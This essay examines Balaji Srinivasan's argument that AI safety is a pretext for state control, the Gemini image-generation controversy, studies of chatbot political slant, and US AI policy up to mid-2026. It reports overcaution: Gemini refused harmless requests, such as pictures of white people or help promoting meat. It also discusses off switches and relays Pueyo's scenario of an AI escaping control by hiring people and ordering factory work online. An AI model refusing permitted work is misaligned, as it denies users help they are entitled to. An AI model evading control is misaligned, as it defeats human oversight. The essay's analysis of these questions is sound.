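# Balaji Srinivasan on "woke AI", Google Gemini and alignment as ideological control

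## Srinivasan's argument that AI safety means AI control

Balaji Srinivasan (born 1980) is an American-born investor and entrepreneur, now a citizen of Singapore. He co-founded the genetic-testing company Counsyl, joined the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz as a general partner in 2013, and was the first chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, which he left in 2019. In *The Network State* (2022) he proposed that online communities pool money, buy land in many places and eventually seek diplomatic recognition as countries. He similarly expects many strong AI models serving different cultures, which he calls polytheistic AI, while others expect one dominant model. He argues that once governments take up "AI safety", it becomes a way to control who may build and run AI.

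A language model such as the one behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a company adjusts by training on enormous amounts of text. The trained model can continue almost any text, including text that would embarrass the company. The company therefore trains it again on examples and ratings of good answers. This later training, or tuning, shapes how the model answers and what it refuses. Ganesh Ramakrishnan, who directs the Indian government-funded project BharatGen, was referring to this stage when he spoke to the magazine Shaastra of "the values embedded in post-training". The company usually also adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user normally does not see. Alignment means making an AI system act on intended goals and values, whoever's values those may be. When a company publishes a model's weights ("open weights"), outsiders can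 run the model themselves and retune it to their own values.

"Woke AI" is a critics' label for chatbots and image generators that they believe companies have tuned to progressive political views. The term caught on within weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. By the following March, Fortune (2023) was reporting that Elon Musk planned to respond with a "based" AI company, using the conservative counter-term. In December 2022, the investor Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Srinivasan's old firm, wrote that AI regulation, AI ethics, AI safety and AI censorship were "the same thing", in posts that the blog Chicago Boyz reproduced. Srinivasan made a similar argument a year later, but he was worried about who may own the computers, whereas Andreessen had been worried about what a chatbot may say.

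### From a poor safety record to a "software FDA"

He made that case at length on 11 December 2023 in *Balaji Srinivasan on Polytheistic AI, Human-AI Symbiosis, and Prospects for AI Control*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast in which he spoke with the host, Nathan Labenz, for more than two hours. This was before the row over Google's Gemini image generator, which began in February 2024. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* described that row, which concerned rewritten prompts and images of racially diverse Nazis.

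Srinivasan starts from the American government's record on safety, mainly on nuclear technology and COVID-19. He says fear-driven rules in the 1970s left the country with nuclear weapons and far less nuclear power than it could have had. Regulators required reactors to be as low-risk as reasonably achievable and so, by his account, kept adding safety measures until nuclear energy cost as much as other energy sources. He also alleges that the United States government funded work in Wuhan that produced the COVID-19 virus, and that nobody lost a job over it. He calls this "credibly alleged" and a reasonable hypothesis, but the origin of the virus remains in dispute. He also cites the risk of nuclear war with Russia over Ukraine. He concludes that a government that gambles with millions of lives and punishes no one does not care about safety, so when it asks for power over AI in the name of safety,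 it must want the power.

The two main examples do not fit together as neatly as he suggests. His nuclear story is about regulators who were too cautious, and his COVID story is about officials who were reckless. On a charitable reading, the state in both cases kept the dangerous capability for itself (the warheads, the pathogen research) while ordinary people got either restrictions or the consequences, which would support his suspicion. But a government can also neglect safety out of incompetence or inattention, so he needs to show separately that the motive was control.

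Srinivasan gives two motives for controlling AI. The first is status. He says social media upset the standing of people in Washington, who are determined not to let crypto and AI do it again and want to freeze the social order "in amber". The second is income. Programmers need no licence and just adopt AI tools, but doctors and lawyers need licences and have strong lobbies. Together with journalists, artists and screenwriters, they make up much of what he calls Blue America, the Democratic-leaning part of the country. He expects them to demand protection from AI, much as factory workers wanted protection from Chinese imports. Srinivasan describes the safety researchers' concern as "a whole separate thing, but it's going to be used". He calls technologists who want the government to guarantee AI safety naive and, borrowing a phrase, "useful idiots". He thinks they lend respectable arguments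 to people with other aims, but he doesn't accuse them of faking their fears.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 singled out models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a figure Srinivasan compares with the apocryphal remark that 640 kilobytes of memory should be enough for anybody. He grants that the threshold affected almost no one at the time, but says the first income tax form was also short and applied only to the very rich. He expects a precedent of this kind to expand into a "software FDA", an agency that would regulate computing the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, by requiring approval before sale. His quarrel with the FDA is older than this argument. Donald Trump's team considered him for FDA commissioner in 2017, and the episode title of the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Balaji Srinivasan* (2022) mentioned fixing the agency. If such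 regulation arrives, he thinks San Francisco could become the Xerox PARC of AI, a reference to the laboratory that invented much of personal computing while other companies profited from it.

Srinivasan describes the same government as strong enough to crush an industry and too weak to clean the streets of San Francisco. He reconciles these claims by arguing that American regulators will hold "more power over fewer people". He thinks they can stifle AI in the places that still obey them, while China, India and perhaps Texas go their own way. This makes his forecast coherent, but it also means that a regulator in Washington could do rather less harm to AI as a whole than the rest of his language suggests.

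### Blue AI, Red AI, Chinese AI and decentralized AI

Srinivasan divides the AI industry into four groups, based on which places act independently. OpenAI and Google DeepMind are Blue AI. Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company, may turn out to be Red AI, the Republican-leaning counterpart. He expects Chinese AI to be the most centralized, and strong because the government can order its population to label data and can draw on apps that nearly everyone uses. Decentralized AI is AI that people can run without permission from any one company or government. He expects its builders to ignore copyright and train on every film and book, using money from crypto fortunes and quite possibly servers in India.

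Srinivasan used a similar scheme before he turned to AI. On Tim Ferriss's podcast, he set "woke capital" against "communist capital" and "crypto capital", according to the notes at tim.blog. He places companies on the AI map by where their people live and which government they answer to. He calls much of the AI workforce loyal to the "DC sphere" and points out that many of them live in San Francisco, but he does not quote any answers from a Blue model.

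### What he counts as safety

Srinivasan defines AI safety narrowly, as whether people can turn the system off and stop it from controlling drones. He asks Labenz several times, "where's the actuator?", meaning the thing through which software would act on the world. He argues that an AI could kill people only through machines or through humans under its influence. In his view, there are too few internet-connected robots for an AI to do it through machines, and by the time there are enough, their owners will hold separate cryptographic keys, so no single system will be able to seize them all. He compares humans acting under an AI's influence to a cult or a terrorist cell, which states know how to fight. He also argues that Apple, Google or Microsoft could wipe out a rogue program by pushing an update to a billion devices.

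Labenz had described how researchers at the organisation FAR AI beat a superhuman Go program with a strategy that any decent human player would have easily beaten. Srinivasan suggests that with open weights, people could always search a model for similar weak points and find the "power words" that make it power down. He is right to call this a conjecture, because an input that confuses a model won't necessarily stop it. Labenz pointed out in the same exchange that access to a language model's weights also helps people find jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to do what its makers trained it to refuse.

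A more serious problem is that the kind of AI Srinivasan most wants to protect from the state would, by his own test, be the hardest to turn off. The off switch in his example belongs to three very large American companies. His closest example of a system that nobody can switch off is Bitcoin, which is decentralized and which millions of people keep running. Decentralized AI would resemble Bitcoin in this respect. He would presumably reply by appealing to balance, since he says proliferation is good because if everybody has a model, nobody has an advantage. That is a different idea of safety from an off switch, and he doesn't say how the two fit together.

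### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who repeat Srinivasan's argument that AI safety means AI control may be making any of three independent claims: that companies tune their models to an ideology, that the state uses safety as a pretext for power, or that communities should run their own models.

He argues for the pretext. All the steps above, from Wuhan to the software FDA, belong to it.

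Srinivasan only implies, through the label "Blue AI", that companies tune their models to an ideology. He said nothing in the interview about the politics of ChatGPT's answers, though people had been complaining about them for a year. He used the word "woke" once, about people who avoid generalizing about cultures. When Labenz mentioned offensive chatbot output, Srinivasan dismissed it as "not world ending". He still held that view in 2025, when he wrote in *AI is polytheistic, not monotheistic* that killer AI already exists in the form of drones, and that image generators and chatbots are not the thing to worry about.

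Srinivasan mostly predicts that communities will have their own AIs, rather than recommending it. "We're all gonna have our own AI gods," he tells Labenz, and he imagines an AI Jesus or an AI Lee Kuan Yew (Singapore's first prime minister) that knows a people's whole history, with engineers tending it as priests tend a temple. He says "maybe" every surviving civilization will crowdfund its own AI. He comes closer to a recommendation when he says he wants India to host "generic AI", as it once built a generic drug industry. His posts of November 2023 apparently went further. A reader of Tomas Pueyo's newsletter Uncharted Territories summarised one as saying that several open-source AIs, competing and cooperating, offer the best way to solve alignment. That would make the forecast a safety proposal, but the wording is the reader's, not Srinivasan's.

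### Labenz's explanation of tuning

Labenz, who describes himself as a techno-optimist libertarian on almost every issue, said chatbots refuse things because developers train them not to offend people. The developers want to sell to corporate customers, who do not want an offensive chatbot. Srinivasan did not dispute this.

Microsoft's experience makes the explanation believable. In 2016 the company released a chatbot, Tay, on Twitter, and shut it down after it began producing racial slurs. OpenAI wanted to avoid a repeat, according to USA Today's *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?* (2023), but a critic quoted there complained that the company had "overcorrected" and favoured the left. Any business would suppress slurs, whatever its staff believed, but commercial motives do not obviously explain the favouritism he alleged. When Brookings tested ChatGPT in mid-April 2023, it would write a poem about President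 Biden but refused to write one about Donald Trump. By early May it was willing to write the Trump poem.

Critics did allege that the bias was intentional. UnHerd (2022) cited the researcher David Rozado, who thought the most likely cause of ChatGPT's left-leaning answers was training text with too many establishment sources, but it argued that explicit OpenAI policies also played a part. Albergotti (2023), at Semafor, presented ChatGPT's reluctance to discuss Trump as something it had learned inadvertently. Some of the measurements were also unreliable. In a criticism relayed by Willison (2023) in *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that one widely shared paper on the subject had tested an older model and forced it to choose among multiple-choice answers. The poem alone is not enough to tell whether an asymmetry that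 disappears in a few weeks was covered up, as critics see it, or fixed as a bug, as engineers do.

Labenz drew a different lesson from the refusals. Developers had tried to stop their models from saying certain things, but a slightly clever user could still get the models to say them. He took this as an early sign that control was not keeping pace with capability, which had leapt from GPT-2 to GPT-4 in four years. If he is right, both men should worry about whether anyone can control the AI, which is a different meaning of "AI control" from Srinivasan's political one.

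### What if the AI does not stay under control?

Labenz's main objection was that Srinivasan's whole analysis takes AI to be a more or less normal technology. Most safety researchers would be relieved to see a future in which film studios sue Indian AI firms in Indian courts, because they fear systems that outthink people and act without them.

Srinivasan answered that AI's power has limits. Even a very intelligent AI couldn't make long-range predictions about chaotic systems or forge a digital signature without the private key. To survive without human help, it would need robots to dig ore, build data centres and defend them. It also couldn't simply hypnotize a workforce, because workers have their own interests and may defect, as a chief executive's employees do.

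These limits are real, but they support a weaker conclusion than he draws. Chaos hampers human defenders as much as the AI. In the 2025 essay he says that AI "provably" cannot solve cryptographic equations, but the security of everyday cryptography rests on unproven assumptions. He concedes in the interview that some of it would fail if P equals NP (roughly, if every problem whose solution is easy to check were also easy to solve). His point about defecting workers overlooks wages. Pueyo objected in Uncharted Territories that an AI could open companies and bank accounts online, hire people remotely and send blueprints to a factory in China. Those people would be neither hypnotized nor drones, and they might not know whom they worked for.

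Labenz pressed a slower scenario, in which people gradually lose their place in the economy, as a species loses its habitat. He cited a Google DeepMind study of difficult diagnoses in which the AI alone did better than doctors using the AI. Srinivasan agreed that massive economic disruption was "definitely" coming, but treated it as a normal part of life, in which some people make more money and others lose their jobs. He also insisted that AI is "amplified intelligence", a tool with a human always at the keyboard, which was a fair description of most use in 2023. In the 2025 essay he still held that agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps, could not set complex goals or check their own work. That claim soon became outdated, though he allowed in the essay that the limits might be overcome.

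### A bad regulator and a real risk

Even if Srinivasan is right about Washington's motives, the danger from AI could still be real. In his own best example, he blames governments for COVID-19 because he thinks research on pathogens can kill millions of people. The more harm he attributes to the alleged leak, the stronger the case that somebody should restrain dangerous research, whether or not the government that funded it should be the one to do so.

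Near the end, Labenz asked Srinivasan whether, if a couple of government laboratories did cause the pandemic, the remedy would be to send a pathogen-engineering kit to every home. Srinivasan immediately agreed that one bad option does not make its opposite good. He could imagine a competent government striking the right balance, but did not believe this one would. He compared this to investors hearing the same pitch from ten founders when only one of them is building Facebook. His considered view is therefore about who can be trusted to act, and a regulator's record and motives are good evidence on that question but not on what an advanced AI could do.

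Others separate the two questions more consistently. Dean Ball, a former White House staffer, told Wiblin that AI-assisted bioweapons research is obviously a real threat, but he still preferred a government that reacts to events to one that tries to get ahead of them. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz opposed laws that dictate training techniques because governments are too slow to undo a bad requirement. He would hold developers strictly liable for what their systems do, which would give them a reason to be careful without the need for anything like an FDA for software.

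## Google Gemini's images of people in February 2024

Ten weeks after Srinivasan called Google DeepMind "Blue AI", Google's Gemini chatbot became the best-known example for critics of "woke AI". Users who asked it for images of Vikings or America's founding fathers got racially diverse groups of people. The case is relevant to Srinivasan's implied claim that companies tune their models to an ideology. Google admitted the tuning, but its purpose and the reason it went so wrong are still disputed.

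### From launch to pause, and back

Google added image generation to its chatbot, then called Bard, at the start of February 2024. On 1 February, Dotson (2024) illustrated a news article with an image from Bard. Google renamed the chatbot Gemini on 8 February, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google apologizes over Gemini image generation inaccuracies* (2024). A separate model, Imagen 2, produced the pictures.

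By 20 February, users were posting on X the images Gemini had produced when asked for the founding fathers, Vikings, the Pope and German soldiers of 1943 (an indirect request for Nazis). The Australian Academy of the Humanities' *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI* describes the people in these images as almost exclusively Black, Asian or otherwise non-white. The newsletter Stratechery noted that Gemini also seemed to refuse every request for white men. Platformer reported that the New York Post ran a cover story, which House Republicans reposted with the caption "Joe Biden's America".

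On 21 February Google's communications team defended showing a range of people in general but said Gemini was "missing the mark here". The next day the company paused Gemini's generation of images of people. On 23 February Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, published Google's explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), in which he blamed two faults: Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range makes no sense, and the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

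In a harsher memo to staff, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that some responses had "shown bias" and were "completely unacceptable", and he promised structural changes and better checks before launches, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2024). Google co-founder Sergey Brin told an audience in San Francisco that the company had "definitely messed up", mostly through poor testing. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported the remark on 4 March in *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’ to work on AI*. Brin also said that Gemini was by then at least 80% better on the cases Google had tested.

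A Google spokesman had told Platformer that an improved version would come "soon". Six months later, on 28 August 2024, Google announced that Gemini would again make pictures of people, using a newer model, Imagen 3. Paying subscribers who wrote in English got the feature first, and Google still ruled out photorealistic pictures of identifiable individuals and any pictures of children.

### How a request for a king goes wrong

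An image model is trained on many captioned pictures and tends to reproduce what is common in them. The journalist John Herrman wrote, in a passage quoted by Platformer, that Midjourney, an early image generator, typically produced a pouting, slightly sexualized portrait of a white person for the one-word prompt "woman". A company with users all over the world has an ordinary commercial reason to correct for this. Raghavan gave the example of a user who asks for football players and may well want to see more than one ethnicity.

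The company can make the correction by tuning the image model until its pictures vary, or by having the chatbot rewrite the user's request before the image model receives it. Platformer reported that Gemini rewrote requests, and that ChatGPT had already been doing the same when it passed requests to OpenAI's image model, DALL-E 3. The account that follows fits the reports and the pictures, but Raghavan's post does not confirm it, because he wrote only of "tuning".

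If a user types "a doctor", the chatbot adds a description to each copy of the request, so that Imagen 2 receives "a South Asian woman doctor", "a Black male doctor" and so on. Every picture still shows a doctor, with details of appearance that the user didn't specify and the rule added.

Now the user types "a medieval English king". The same rule turns this into "a Black African medieval English king", and Imagen 2 draws that. This request doesn't mention race either, so a rule that only checks for words about race will treat the king like the doctor. The two requests differ because of English history, which the rule doesn't take into account. Some users believed they had found evidence of the rewriting. They asked for a medieval English king holding a sign, without specifying what the sign should say. The sign in the image read "black african", apparently because the chatbot had added those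 words to the end of the request.

A better system would first check whether the context already determines who should be in the picture. Gemini's language model could presumably have done this, since it could answer questions about medieval England. The fault was therefore probably easy to fix for kings and Vikings, but present-day requests are harder. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that an image generator must depict history accurately and also show a present in which not all chief executives are white men. Ten pictures of chief executives could match the actual proportions, show what the user would like to see, or give every group an equal share. Someone at the company has to choose among these options, because the goal of accuracy doesn't settle which is right.

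The refusals need a different explanation, because adding a word to a request changes the picture but does not stop the chatbot from making one. Tuning a chatbot on examples of requests to decline can make it decline harmless requests too. If many of the examples involved race, a request for "a white family" may resemble them closely enough to be refused. This explanation is a guess, but it fits Raghavan's statement that the model mistook harmless prompts for sensitive ones.

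Raghavan wrote that Google did not want Gemini to refuse pictures "of any particular group", but he did not explain why users had complained of refusals for white people in particular. General over-caution about race should have blocked requests for Black families about as often as requests for white ones.

### Ideology, culture or haste

In *Google's Gemini Tells Us Exactly What's Wrong with Silicon Valley*, the lawyer and podcast host Stewart Baker (2024) argued that the pictures were entirely deliberate. Marc Andreessen later made a similar claim about chatbots in general, telling the journalist Bari Weiss that what users experience is overwhelmingly "intentional" (quoted in UnHerd).

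Baker is right about the rule, since somebody at Google decided that Gemini should vary the people it showed, but it is much harder to believe that anybody wanted the results. Pictures of Black Nazis serve no obvious progressive cause, and they embarrassed the company across the political spectrum. The refusals fit his reading better, because a political preference would explain why they were lopsided.

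Others blamed Google's culture. According to Mind Matters' *Former Googlers Weren’t Shocked by Gemini* (2024), former employees told The Free Press that Gemini had not surprised them, because the company put ideology ahead of excellence. This account is second-hand, and former employees often have grievances. Ben Thompson of Stratechery thought the most charitable explanation was "abject timidity", a willingness to alter the world's information to avoid criticism. He called for Pichai to resign.

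Fear of criticism deserves more attention as an explanation than it got, because from the outside it looks just like ideology. A fearful company corrects most for the kind of criticism it has already received. In 2015 Google's photo app labelled two Black people as gorillas, and the company spent years living that down. It had never faced similar embarrassment over how it depicted Vikings. Staff with no strong political views might still have pushed the correction much too far in one direction.

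Brin blamed poor testing, which explains how the fault reached the public but not how it got into the product. Willner suspected that the people doing this work at Google lacked the resources to do it properly in the time available. That is plausible, but the cultural explanation could also be true, because testers look for the failures they are worried about. A team worried about stereotypes would have asked for images of doctors and chief executives, been pleased with the variety, and might not have tested historical prompts such as "Viking".

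Most likely, then, Google made a deliberate correction and nobody checked for the opposite mistake. Google's internal records could settle the matter, especially the instruction to vary the people in Gemini's images, the list of requests that staff tried before launch, and any complaints they made. Google's public explanation included none of these. If employees reported the Viking images and managers defended them on principle, Baker is right. If managers agreed that the images were wrong but launched anyway to meet a schedule, the problem was haste. If nobody on a large team thought to ask Gemini for a picture of a white person, the former employees have a point.

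### Srinivasan and Gemini

Web searches have found no comment by Srinivasan from February or March 2024 on these images. In his December 2023 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he mentioned Gemini once, as a model that DeepMind had recently released, and said nothing about its politics. In March 2025 he wrote about ChatGPT's new image generator. The points reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Balaji on the new image release* (2025) concern photo filters, advertising, memes, slides and turning old books into comics.

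Srinivasan had classed Google as Blue AI, so a progressive tilt in Gemini's pictures would presumably not have surprised him. But the episode gives little support to his main argument, which is about the state. There is no sign that an official ordered Google to make its images of Vikings more diverse, and the company withdrew them after about two days of ridicule, without waiting for a regulator to act. Shareholders may have strengthened its resolve afterwards. Quiroz-Gutierrez linked the row to a $90 billion sell-off in the stock of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

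India's government threatened Google that month after Gemini told a user that some experts regard Prime Minister Narendra Modi's policies as fascist. Nover's *A warning from India* reports that Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the minister of state for electronics and information technology, responded on X by accusing the chatbot of breaking several laws. This is close to what Srinivasan means by AI control, since a government was using its legal power over what a model may say about its leader. But it happened in India, where he hoped AI developers would find more freedom than in America.

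Google's defence gives Srinivasan's argument more support. Raghavan justified showing a range of people by noting that Gemini's users come from all over the world, and Platformer added that chatbots often lack information about the user. A company offering one product to everyone has to guess what a typical user wants, and some users will dislike the result. If different cultures ran their own models, as Srinivasan expects, each could choose defaults for a narrower public, though its model would still need to depict historical groups such as the Vikings accurately.

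### Does tuning give chatbots a political slant?

After Google turned off Gemini's images of people, attention moved to its text. Thompson's examples included Gemini's refusals to help promote meat and to write a brief in favour of fossil fuels. A shortage of diverse photographs cannot explain these refusals. Text also matters more to people who rely on a chatbot for facts. In *Should We Fear the Woke A.I.?*, Douthat (2024) imagined a 1956 pulp story about computers that can answer any question, and supposed it would end by revealing a secret.

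Brin conceded that Google's model "leans left in many cases". He said the company did not intend this and did not know the cause. He added that anyone who tested ChatGPT or Grok deeply enough would also find answers that felt far left. Screenshots can't show how common such answers are, because a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time and people mostly share the bad answers. Measuring a slant requires many questions and a fixed way of scoring the answers.

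Critics had cited David Rozado's early work on ChatGPT in 2022, and in July 2024 he published the best-known attempt to measure political slant in chatbots. For *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, he gave 11 political questionnaires to 24 chatbots, and most of the questionnaires placed most of the chatbots left of centre. He also tested five base models, which have not been tuned, and they did not show the same lean. Base models only continue text and are bad at filling in questionnaires, and their answers were so often incoherent that Rozado called this part of the result inconclusive. The difference therefore does not prove that tuning creates the slant.

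His last experiment was more decisive. He tuned a model on politically one-sided text and could move it to the left or to the right, which shows that tuning on a modest amount of text can produce a political slant. It doesn't show that the companies did this on purpose. The people who write and rate sample answers may pass on their own sense of what a reasonable answer sounds like, even if nobody asked for a political result.

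Questionnaires also force a choice, and Narayanan and Kapoor had criticised an earlier study for this flaw. Willison noted that chatbots were far more likely to answer without bias when the two asked an open-ended question instead. People usually ask a chatbot to explain a tax or help with an essay, and few ask whether it "strongly agrees" with a statement about taxes.

Instead of using the questionnaires, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked more than 10,000 Americans to rate 24 models' written answers to 30 political questions for *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025). On 18 of the questions, the raters perceived nearly all the models as leaning left. Both Democrats and Republicans saw the lean, though Republicans thought it was stronger. The raters found OpenAI's models the most slanted and Google's the least, a surprising result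 after the Gemini controversy of February 2024. However, the study measures perception, and an accurate answer can seem slanted if one party disputes the facts.

The companies published their own tests in late 2025, a few months after a federal order aimed at "woke AI" in government purchasing. OpenAI's *Defining and Evaluating Political Bias in LLMs* used about 500 questions on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Another model scored the answers for bias, such as giving only one side, stating a political opinion as the chatbot's own, or dismissing the user's view. OpenAI found that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors. The models showed little bias on neutral questions and more on emotionally charged ones, and charged liberal wording produced more bias than charged conservative wording.

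OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in actual use showed any political bias. The figure is low partly because most people use ChatGPT for things like recipes, code and emails, where there is no political side to take. The share of biased answers to political questions would be more informative, and it must be higher.

Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, tested directly for unequal treatment. For *Measuring Political Bias in Claude*, it wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair asked for the same kind of help for opposite political sides, such as an argument for the Democratic approach to healthcare and another for the Republican approach. A model passed if it helped both sides equally well and equally willingly. Critics had made a similar comparison by hand in 2023 with the Biden and Trump poems.

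| Model (November 2025) | Pairs treated even-handedly |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

Anthropic had an obvious conflict of interest because it designed the test and used Claude to grade it, although Claude did not come first. The gaps among the top four are too small to mean much. More importantly, a model that helps both sides equally can still have a slant. It could write both healthcare essays equally well but lean left when a user asks which policy works better. So these scores and the judgments of the raters in Westwood's study can both be accurate.

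A chatbot can also be even-handed by refusing everybody's requests. *AI 140 trying to hold the line* discusses a separate ranking of chatbots on free expression. American models scored between 58% and 65%, with Grok slightly ahead, while the French company Mistral's model scored 46%. The models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all become noticeably more open over time. For Gemini, that would mean fewer of the refusals that Raghavan had apologised for.

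## US government action on AI models since 2023

When Srinivasan predicted a software FDA in December 2023, the US government had taken one major action on AI, President Biden's executive order of 30 October. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the order was a "compute ban" and "just the beginning". Within three years, writers on both the left and the right were describing a licensing system for American AI models, which Donald Trump's administration had built after repealing Biden's order.

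### What Biden's order required

Biden's 2023 order told the Commerce Department to collect information about models trained with more than 10^26 operations (Federal Register, 2023). Developers had to report their training plans, how they protected the model against theft, who held the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a system do harm. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23 operations. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and computing power. The order did not ban computing or make anyone wait for permission, and a company could release a model that had done badly in the tests if it reported the results.

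Srinivasan was more worried about the precedent than about the number, and compared the threshold to the first form for the income tax, which grew for a century. The text gives him some support. The Commerce Department could redefine the threshold without going back to Congress, and a reporting duty gives an agency a list of companies to regulate later. But the threshold lasted less than fifteen months. Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In a further order, printed in the Federal Register (2025), he had officials review everything agencies had done under the rescinded order.

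The computing threshold was also a crude measure of danger. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* points out that a developer can arrange its training to stay under such a threshold, that better algorithms achieve the same ability with less computing, and that later tuning can change what a model can do without crossing the threshold.

### Trump's order against "woke AI"

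On 23 July 2025 Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which covers the language models that federal agencies buy. He cited the Gemini images as part of his justification, without naming Google. "One major AI model", he wrote, had changed the race or sex of historical figures because its training put diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) ahead of accuracy. Google had admitted only to a badly designed correction. Trump also cited a model that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people, and another that told a user not to "misgender" anyone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

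Under the order, agencies may buy only models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully and admitting uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. A supplier can meet this requirement by disclosing its system prompt or other documents, so a model with an openly declared slant might pass. Suppliers do not normally have to hand over model weights. A supplier that breaks the contract terms and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time can lose the contract and have to pay for removing the model.

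Russell Vought, the White House budget director, issued the detailed guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), on 11 December. He told agencies to request at least an acceptable use policy, a technical summary of the model, user instructions and a channel for complaints about biased answers. An agency that wants more can ask about tuning, system prompts, filters, and any changes the supplier made to satisfy a foreign government. It can also ask for the results of bias tests. Vought's example is a test with paired political prompts, like the one Anthropic had published a month earlier. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their buying procedures. The guidance expires after two years unless the budget director extends it.

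The case for the order is that a government, like any customer, may specify what it buys. Taxpayers of both parties pay for the software, and Trump wrote that the federal government should be "hesitant" to regulate how models work in the private market. Critics object that the state now defines neutrality, and the order's wording partly supports them. DEI is the only ideology Trump named, and his definition of it includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", which are subjects of academic research as well as political terms. An official might call a model ideological for accurately summarising the research on unconscious bias. When Vought restated the neutrality principle, he left out "such as DEI", which makes the rule more even-handed, at least in its wording.

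Enforcement has been weak. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) complained that suppliers assess their own models and that agencies need to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". Her main example is Grok. A coalition that included her own organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, had warned the budget office that Grok had produced claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and Holocaust denial talking points. The administration nevertheless kept expanding its use of Grok, including on a military platform open to more than three million people.

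This looks like partisan favour towards Musk's company, but it could also be simple neglect. According to Hickok, the administration had not yet imposed the "pretty harsh" repercussions that Trump's science adviser had promised for models that are not truth-seeking. A better test would be how officials treat a left-leaning model with an equally bad record.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

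Vought's rules do not bind national security systems, where the government had its worst dispute with a supplier. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the appeals court's opinion.

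Trump and Hegseth then labelled the company a supply chain risk to national security. They ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described these actions in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which the judge called the government's record "slim".

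The California judge ruled for Anthropic in August, but on 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a 2018 law on procurement security. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for seeing a risk, and accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

Unlike a truck maker, any company that tunes its AI models can change how they work after the army has taken delivery. A commander may reasonably worry that an updated model will refuse a task halfway through an operation. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, presented the ruling as confirming that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

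That is a good reason to buy from someone else, but a much poorer reason to stop a contractor from using Claude in non-military work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

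### The June withdrawal and "de facto licensing"

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability. Trump responded on 2 June with *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before other partners got them. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models counted, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. One clause said that nothing in the section authorised mandatory licensing. Two days later, *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) said that this clause ruled out "an FDA for AI" but that the same section laid the groundwork for a mandatory system.

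On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter under export control law. The letter required the company to get a licence before any foreigner, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, a more limited version it had released to the public that week. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

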